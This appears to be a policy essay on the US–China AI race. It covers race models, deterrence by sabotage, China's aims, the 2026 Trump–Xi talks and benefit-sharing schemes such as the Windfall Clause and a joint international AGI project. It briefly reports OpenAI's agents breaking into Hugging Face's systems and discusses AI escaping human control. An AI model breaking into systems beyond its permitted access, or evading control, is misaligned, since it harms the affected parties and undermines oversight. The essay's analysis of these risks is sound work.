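In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su and Jia (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University warn against simply copying nuclear arms control. They argue that comparing AI with nuclear technology hides differences in how the two work and affect the world. Comparing today's rivalry with the Cold War also leaves out every country except the two largest.

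### The case for winning first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give whoever had it a military advantage as decisive as the American-led coalition's over Iraq in 1991. He also thought a close race would be the most dangerous kind, since neither side could stop to fix a safety problem without risking falling behind. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to do more alignment work at the critical time. He wanted much stricter security at AI companies because a rival that stole a model would wipe out the lead at once.

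The 2013 race model supports part of this. In the model, when all teams know one another's capabilities, a larger lead lets the leading team take more safety precautions without being overtaken.

Amodei puts more weight on what an authoritarian government would do with the technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on drone manufacture and so on. He thinks a nation just three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse unlawful orders.

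Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries. Other countries could join by meeting its standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. He attributes much of the current lead to American export controls and wants to tighten them.

The Trump administration has the simpler aim of winning the AI race. Trump declared in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In its 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, the administration treated global dominance in AI as a matter of national security and proposed to achieve it partly by removing regulation and exporting American AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also sees a technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should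 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Amodei disagrees with part of this programme. He criticises treating AI as a tool of trade policy, used to spread American technology around the world. He thinks AI is more like nuclear weapons than telecommunications, so it matters a great deal who gets the chips.

### How much caution a lead can buy

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Gould and Bostock estimate that Amodei's 60-day waiting period would cause a four-month delay. If the gap is still about seven months, American companies could adopt the waiting period and keep a lead of roughly three months.

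The same lead is too short to allow the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk, let alone the many years that the AI Futures Project considers necessary. Tighter chip controls might lengthen the lead. An American slowdown might also slow China a little, since followers learn from the leaders' published research and model outputs. But if safety requires years, the United States would eventually need either a much larger lead or China's cooperation.

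A lead also results in caution only if the leader chooses to use it that way. Trump has instead treated the American lead as a reason not to slow down. On 26 September he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He said that people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". Aschenbrenner's argument does not support a government that intends to keep its whole lead and use none of it for safety.

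### Why racing may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions that people who want to race usually make: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their own survival first. They argue that a rival would therefore have a strong reason to attack as the leader got close, before it was too late. Both sides would also have little time to make sure they could control what they were building. And if a democracy did win, the people in charge of its superintelligence might become too powerful for its courts and voters to restrain.

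"The Manhattan Trap" (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) concludes that states face a trust dilemma, where each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where each would gain by racing even if the other held back.

Which of these applies depends on how dangerous the race is and how much a government dislikes sharing power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values winning safely at 100, a world in which both countries hold back at 80, and a war or a loss of control at 0. If there is a 5 percent chance of disaster even when both hold back, the expected value of holding back together is 76. If *c* is the chance that a race ends in disaster, the expected value of racing against a rival that holds back is 100(1 − *c*), so racing is better only when *c* is below 24 percent. A government that values the shared outcome at only 50, because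 it deeply distrusts its rival, would race unless *c* was above 52.5 percent.

People can accept Katzke and Futerman's account of the dangers and still disagree with their conclusion. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance, or even a balance of power with China, would be almost as bad as extinction will tolerate a very risky race, while someone who mainly fears losing control of AI will not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

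The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is weakest when AI gives the leading state a large but not decisive advantage. A rival would probably not start a nuclear war over a lead it might still close, so the leader could gain a lot from racing without provoking an attack. Many advantages in history have been of this kind. But racing would still make a loss of control more likely, regardless of how the rival reacts.

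Rendall and colleagues distinguish three dangers: a country that starts a race may lose it, the race may cause a war, and AI may escape human control. They discuss war in the most detail. Governments might hand more military decisions to AI, including decisions about nuclear weapons, to react faster. The Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system, the "dead hand", and a weaker state that was falling behind might want something similar.

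Uncertainty about AI could also lead to war more directly. Two governments that disagree about how much AI has changed the balance of power may both expect to win a war, and one of them may not know that the other has already broken into its systems. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, so an AI race would add to the reasons for fighting over the island.

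Rendall and colleagues do not think a preventive war is likely at present. Most leaders probably regard superintelligence as science fiction, and would be very unlikely to attack a nuclear power for building data centres. But leaders who dismiss superintelligence also have little reason to take precautions against losing control of it, and they could change their minds suddenly if a rival's AI began to improve itself very quickly.

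AI might also make peace easier by helping inspectors monitor arms agreements and giving leaders better information in a crisis. But these benefits do not require one country to develop general AI first.

### The effect of talking about a race

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the language of racing could do harm even if nobody was racing. It makes careful deliberation and public consultation look like unacceptable delays. It also presents researchers in other countries as opponents, which discourages cooperation on safety. And it can start a race, because a government that hears a rival talk about winning has reason to speed up. They suggested describing AI as a shared project for the common good.

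The security dilemma makes their last argument plausible. If Chinese leaders hear that American leaders want unchallenged dominance, they will put less trust in American assurances that the technology is for medicine and business. Amodei's coalition has the same problem. He wants it to put democracies in a position to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments, and Chinese leaders would take that as a threat, whatever the coalition's founders intended.

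Softer language would not remove the rivalry. China would still see the export controls, and each government would still know that the other could use AI in a war. Rhetoric probably matters most when officials face a close decision, such as whether to respond to an ambiguous move. After Amodei's first essay on pacing, Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House, a British think tank, argued in *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not use it as cover for escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

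### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to stop a race without relying on trust. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", which they described in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), states would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. Because every state would expect this, none would try.

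The sabotage could escalate in steps. A rival would first spy on the project, then covertly damage its training runs, perhaps with the help of insiders. It could then openly launch cyberattacks on power stations or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought states were already in roughly this position. To keep the situation stable, they wanted governments to make clear in advance what they would do, and to build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

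The plan needs no treaty, and a government could adopt it even if it believed none of its rival's promises. It also gives both sides a reason to accept inspections, since a state that can prove it is not building superintelligence is less likely to be attacked.

The main objection is that a state would have trouble knowing when to attack. Nuclear deterrence depends on a threat to retaliate after an event that nobody could miss. With AI, a state would have to act before the event, using intelligence about a gradual process inside another country's companies. It might start a war over an ordinary product if it acted too early, or find that the other side had already won if it waited for certainty.

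Sabotage might also fail. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Suppose a project can continue as long as one of its data centres survives, and a rival attacks each data centre once, with an independent 80 percent chance of success each time. The rival has an 80 percent chance of stopping a project with one data centre, but only a 33 percent chance with five. Destroying four of the five would still slow the project considerably, but the delay might not be worth the risk of retaliation by a nuclear power.

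A government might risk war to sabotage a rival's AI project if it thought it was about to lose everything, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Deterrence by sabotage is therefore least reliable against routine progress and most likely to operate in an acute crisis, when a mistake would also be most dangerous. Rivals may behave this way without an agreement, which is mainly a reason to reach one.

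### Is China racing for superintelligence?

China is competing in AI, and its 2017 national plan set a goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That goal does not require building superintelligence as fast as possible, and most of what Beijing has published concerns using AI throughout the economy. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but it set no date for general AI.

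China also seems to be spending much less than the United States. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI could reach $98 billion that year, including government money. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta alone spent well over $300 billion on capital projects in 2025. The comparison is rough because not all of the American money went into AI, and because construction is cheaper in China. Still, with a gap of more than three to one, China does not appear to be making an all-out effort to finish first.

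China's choice of chips is further evidence that it expects a long competition. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy, and that there had been few Chinese orders because the country was trying to develop its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". A government that expected the race to end within a couple of years would probably want its companies to buy the best chips they could get. China seems to care more about independence from American suppliers.

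Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced that the company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Still, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly take general AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. American companies are also pursuing recursive self-improvement, so Chinese companies could enter the dangerous part of a race without their government deciding to do so.

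Chinese officials also take the dangers more seriously than Americans often assume. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers warned about. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

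However, the essay does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. A government can also worry about losing control of AI and decide that it must therefore build the technology itself, as many American leaders have.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The public evidence supports this conclusion, though it cannot rule out a secret project. ÓhÉigeartaigh went further, titling a 2026 chapter on the AI race "The most dangerous fiction".

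The case for an American lead requires only that China would overtake the United States if American companies stopped, whether or not China is racing now. Chinese companies have usually been months behind, so a long American pause would probably give them the lead even at their present speed. The evidence about China's aims does weaken the case for rushing. If China is following at a distance, the United States can delay modestly without losing its lead, and an American crash programme might create the rival effort it was meant to beat.

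### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, is the best-known case of a race against a rival that turned out not to be close to building one. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, which warned President Roosevelt that such bombs were possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Many scientists later joined the project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first.

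By 1942, the German army had decided that an atomic bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war, and Germany never attempted industrial-scale production. The Allies did not know this. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that the German work was still at an early stage. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of that year, after learning that the Germans had given up. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

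The scientists' fear was reasonable in 1939. Germany had excellent physicists, and a German bomb would have been a catastrophe, so they were right not to wait for proof. The more useful lesson is that secrecy hid each side's progress for years, and that the project continued after its original reason disappeared. By then it had other purposes, above all the war against Japan.

An AI race could continue even more easily after the reason for it had gone, because companies would still have customers and investors to satisfy, whatever intelligence agencies learned about China. But governments today can find out much more about each other than the Allies could in wartime. Chinese companies publish research and release models that anyone can test, and American and Chinese officials meet regularly.

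### Talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the September summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government uses "AI".

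The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's systems, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's in July, Beijing might mistake an accident for an attack by the US government. A quick explanation through the incident channel could prevent retaliation.

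For that to work, each side has to know when to call the other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify a call or what each side would have to tell the other. A government might also be reluctant to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a model.

The leaders differed on anything more ambitious. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that at the summit Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs. Immediately afterward, Trump said he would "rather not integrate" American and Chinese work on AI, explaining, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that he had turned down joint safety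 work, even as he announced his voluntary accord with American companies.

His objection applies to some kinds of cooperation much more than others. Research on making models more reliable can also make them more useful, so sharing it might help China catch up. Warning another government about an accident, or agreeing on how to inspect data centres, gives away much less.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists these curbs among the threats to the two countries' improving relations. At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*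 (2026).

The next day Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Bessent described one of them, an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would considerably extend a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The scope of Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI is uncertain. Bessent spoke of both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target would break a rule covering any military decision, but perhaps not one covering only major actions. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

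Even a precise agreement would cover only how armed forces use AI, and would leave companies in both countries free to develop it as fast as they liked. It could still reduce the danger that a race would lead to war, and Bessent argued that it was possible because it had "nothing to do with competition". Such agreements are probably the easiest place to start, since the country in the lead can stay there and the other can go on catching up.

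Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The consultant George Chen told Ng that both governments may prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm trade, which could build trust for harder ones, including AI and chips.

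## Sharing the gains so that winning matters less

Inspections, waiting periods and treaties restrain competitors who still badly want to win. Another way to slow a race is to promise the losers a share of the gains, because a developer that loses less by coming second has less reason to cut back on safety. Sharing is also fair, since everyone bears the risk. Asilomar's principle 23 expresses a similar idea, that superintelligence should benefit all humanity.

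### The common good principle

The wording of principle 23 goes back to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, his "common good principle" would allow people to develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals". The Asilomar version adds "rather than one state or organization". Bostrom thought collaboration should start early, while nobody knew who would gain most from it. But few people took the subject seriously at that stage, so a general principle was perhaps the most anyone could agree on.

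*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) makes the fairness argument most clearly. A little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the danger if someone built superintelligence, so she should share the benefits if it went well. No one could compensate her afterwards if she died. This is a good argument for sharing the benefits, but it does not justify developers imposing any risk they like as long as they pay for it.

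*Democratising AI* (2023) gives another reason to share the gains, which is that AI companies profit from training data that people took centuries to produce. That would justify a payment even if AI were perfectly safe.

Sharing can also appeal to people who care only about themselves. Bostrom and his co-authors compare it to insurance. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, and most people would rather have a guaranteed share of a fortune than a small chance of getting all of it.

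### How much sharing would calm a race

In the 2013 race model, teams take more risks when enmity is high, meaning that each loses a lot if a rival succeeds instead. Suppose there are two teams and the loser gets nothing, so enmity is 1. Now suppose the winner has to hand its rival a share *t* of the prize. The winner keeps 1 − *t*, and coming second costs a team 1 − 2*t*. Enmity is the second amount divided by the first:

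e = (1 − 2t)/(1 − t).

If µ = 1 and neither team knows its own or the other's capability, each chooses a safety level of 1/(2e), where e is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If the winner gives away a quarter of the gains, enmity falls to 2/3 and the risk to 25 percent. If the winner gives away a third, enmity falls to 1/2 and the risk to zero. Sharing helps less when the teams know more about capabilities.

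| Share for the loser | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| One quarter | 0.67 | 25% | 60% | 52% |
| One third | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two fifths | 0.33 | 0% | 50% | 30% |

The teams themselves would gain from such a deal. In the first column of risks, a team without a deal has a 50 percent chance of winning, and the prize has a 50 percent chance of surviving, so the team's expected share is a quarter of the prize. If the deal gives the loser a third of the prize, the prize is safe and each team's expected share is half.

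Giving the loser a smaller share might be enough if extra money matters less to people as they get richer. If the value of the prize grew with the square root of its size, giving the loser a fifth would eliminate the risk in the no-information case. *Superintelligence 28* points out that the value of extra money would fall less if it could buy extra years of life.

The winner has to give away a much larger share of the gains when there are more competitors. With five teams and the original, linear values, it would have to give away about 76 percent, leaving it with 24 percent and each rival with 19.

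All this assumes that the teams believe the promise. If both think the winner is only 50 percent likely to keep it, a promised third is worth a sixth, and the risk in the two-team case is 37.5 percent instead of zero.

The calculation also treats the prize as money, but a government that expects its rival to dominate it will not be reassured by a share of the money. Suppose half the prize's value is power over other people, which the winner keeps. Even if the winner split the money equally, enmity would still be 2/3 and the risk 25 percent.

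### The Windfall Clause

Under the best-developed plan for companies, they would commit by contract to donate part of any enormous profit from AI, long before earning it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes rates structured like income tax brackets and based on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy.

| Part of profits, as a share of world output | Portion the company donates |
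|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If a company earned $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion, it would owe about $488 billion under the pledge that year, or just under a tenth of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues calculated that if a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of earning that much by 2060, the pledge would cost it an expected $649 million in 2010 dollars. That is about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

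The clause would bind only companies that signed it, and no frontier developer appears to have done so. Directors have to act in their company's interest, but American courts usually defer to them on donations. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should consider what the directors expected the pledge to cost when they made it. They compare the pledge with the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year the company was valued at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax, but nobody could have called them excessive at the time. By the same reasoning, the pledge is harder to justify now, because the directors of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars cannot treat a windfall as a remote possibility.

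It is less obvious that donations would slow a race. If the winner gives half its prize to strangers and the loser gets nothing, the race is still all or nothing, but for a smaller prize. Enmity stays at 1, and the danger does not change. Donations help only if the losing company also values the good they do.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to the 2013 model and finds that companies often gain by signing, especially when the race is dangerous. In one example with two companies, both would be better off pledging the entire windfall if they valued donated money at least 60 percent as much as money they kept.

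That is a lot to ask of investors. Even if two companies valued the donations as much as their own profits, a pledge of just under a tenth would reduce the risk only from 50 to about 45 percent in the simplest case. The rates O'Keefe and colleagues proposed therefore improve fairness more than safety, unless one company's profits reach a large part of world output.

### What became of OpenAI's profit cap

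When OpenAI (2019) set up a for-profit company, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with everything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. It expected to negotiate lower caps with later investors. Altman explained the worry behind the cap in 2020, saying that AGI might capture all future value in the universe, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have" (quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*).

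The cap began to weaken before OpenAI removed it. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change the company had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 would pass 600 within ten years.

In a May 2025 letter to staff, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies" (OpenAI, 2025). eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reported that the restructuring that October removed the cap. All the owners now hold ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the stake of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, at 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion. The foundation will get more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor,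 2025) announced that the foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks.

Altman's reason is partly convincing. A company that grew from $3 billion to $300 billion could reach a hundredfold cap without coming close to dominating the economy. But OpenAI could have solved this problem by tying the cap to world output, as the Windfall Clause does. Instead, the public gave up the most in the extreme case that had worried Altman, because the nonprofit would have received every further dollar once all investors had reached the cap. Now it gets about a quarter, plus whatever the extra shares are worth. In return, it already has a large fortune, without waiting for investors to reach their caps.

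### Public funds and capital accounts

In 2026 American politicians and company leaders proposed giving citizens a direct share of the gains from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious plan in June, arguing in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. His bill would require the companies it covers to pay a one-time tax of half their stock. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* that the bill would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, and that the resulting fund would pay dividends to taxpayers and support education, health care and housing.

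Sanders expects the fund to hold nearly $7 trillion, according to Newsday (2026). If it paid out 4 percent a year entirely in cash, each American would receive about $800.

Congress has not passed the bill, and Mollenkamp thought it unlikely to become law under the Republicans, who are about to lose Congress but keep the presidency. Prokerala's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) describes a Congressional Research Service report warning that companies or shareholders could also challenge the bill in court as unconstitutional.

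OpenAI has suggested something much smaller. *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США* (Сизов, 2026) relays a July Financial Times report that Altman had offered 5 percent of the company to a national fund and wanted other AI companies to give similar stakes. The talks were preliminary, and the fund would probably need approval from Congress. Trump is also interested, and his government has already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) notes that no legal mechanism exists for giving the public a share of AI companies. At a valuation of $850 billion, 5 percent of OpenAI would have a one-time value of about $125 per American.

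Amodei would wait to see how many jobs AI destroys. If it permanently reduces the demand for labour, he suggests a universal basic income paid for by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone investments. Taxpayers would have to comply once a government adopted these ideas, but Amodei doesn't specify a tax rate or say how high unemployment must be before payments start.

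A generous dividend alone would not slow a race. If the government took half of whichever company won, the remaining shareholders would still get something for winning and nothing for losing. Sanders's fund could have more effect because it would own half of every major AI company, with votes and board seats. The fund would profit whichever company won, so it would have little reason to let them endanger each other. But the government would also earn more when AI companies grew quickly, which could make it regulate them less strictly. A 5 percent stake would probably give it too few votes to restrain any of them.

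All the national funds would also leave out most of the people who bear the risk, because they live in other countries.

### A joint international project

Competitors could also build the technology together, which would leave no close rival to outrun. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out one detailed plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran communications satellites.

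The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other founders would share 15 percent. Another 23 percent would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. The last 10 percent would go to all countries that stopped training frontier models, half of it divided equally and half by population. These countries would also get cheap but restricted access to the AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

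A treaty would bind members, and payments would depend on the project's returns. No government has adopted the plan, which its author calls tentative.

The plan would do more for fairness than OpenAI's offer, since even countries that invested nothing would own a share. It is less clear whether it would satisfy China, the main rival of the United States. China's free share, allocated by population, would be just under 1 percent. China could buy more, but as long as it stayed outside, it would have to rely on the promise about sovereignty, which matters more than the shares and is harder to believe.

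*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) develops a model closer to current practice, though Bostrom says he is not highly confident in it. Companies would build AGI under government rules, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. This would need no new international body. Foreign investors would lose less if an American company won. But a girl in Azerbaijan probably has no savings to invest, so the model needs a public fund or something similar to be fair to people like her.

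### Whose ideals?

People don't agree on what "widely shared ethical ideals" are, so a developer could claim to serve them while doing whatever it liked. Even human rights treaties lack universal agreement. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn note that almost every country has ratified the two main covenants, but China has not ratified the one on civil and political rights, and the United States has not ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights.

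People who disagree about the ideal society can agree on a minimum, such as having enough to live on and control over their own life, which nearly everyone wants. Great wealth would also make that minimum cheap to provide. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy in which 5 percent of output could give every person $40,000 a year. World output would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, which would take about four decades at 10 percent annual growth. In a world that rich, they argue, whether the winner shares anything at all matters much more than how generous it is.

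This reply works well for income but less well for power. A guaranteed income would not settle who decides what a superintelligence may do.

### Would a joint project be too powerful?

A single project with no competitors could become more dangerous than any of the companies it replaced. Forethought's plan includes safeguards against this. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Each founder would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and the files that make up the model would be encrypted and divided among the founders.

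These would restrain the United States on the largest questions, but its 52 percent would let it settle most others alone. Half the data centres would also be on American soil, where a government determined to break the treaty might disable the switches. The project might also bring AGI sooner, because the plan calls for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Its author accepts this risk in exchange for a lead large enough to allow pauses.

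Two companies could share the gains without merging by exchanging stock, so that each profited if the other won. Their independence would preserve a check on both, but the exchange would probably raise the same antitrust problems as an agreement to slow down.

### Sharing money without spreading danger

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that rivals could also reduce enmity by sharing technologies and discoveries. Sharing a dangerous model could backfire, since a country that received a copy could remove its safeguards or lose it to thieves, and nobody could take it back.

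Other countries could get most of the benefits of general AI without having a copy of it. The developer could share profits, medicines or supervised access, as Forethought proposes for countries outside its project. But the developer could withdraw supervised access during a dispute, so a country that depended on it for its hospitals or its defence would have reason to build its own AI. Supervised access therefore works better alongside shares or other property that the developer cannot easily take back.

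### Whether the winner would pay

Promises to share the gains are easiest to make before anyone knows who will win, but they are hardest to enforce after someone has won. OpenAI dropped its profit cap after six years, while the prize was still uncertain. A company or state with superintelligence might have far more opportunity to break its promises. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner could become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

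They do find that companies rarely want to abandon the pledge altogether when they learn how capable their rivals are. However, this applies during the race, when the pledge also makes rivals more careful. After the race, the winner has already had that benefit and would save money by not paying. A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe also gains nothing from joining late.

The best remedy is to transfer something before the race ends. The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares, so it no longer depends on a future board's generosity as it did under the cap. Rivals could likewise exchange shares now, or put chips and data centres under joint control. Shares hold their value only if courts can protect them, so transfers of wealth are most useful if the winner becomes very rich but remains subject to the law. If the winner could ignore the law, the others would need physical control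 over part of the system itself.
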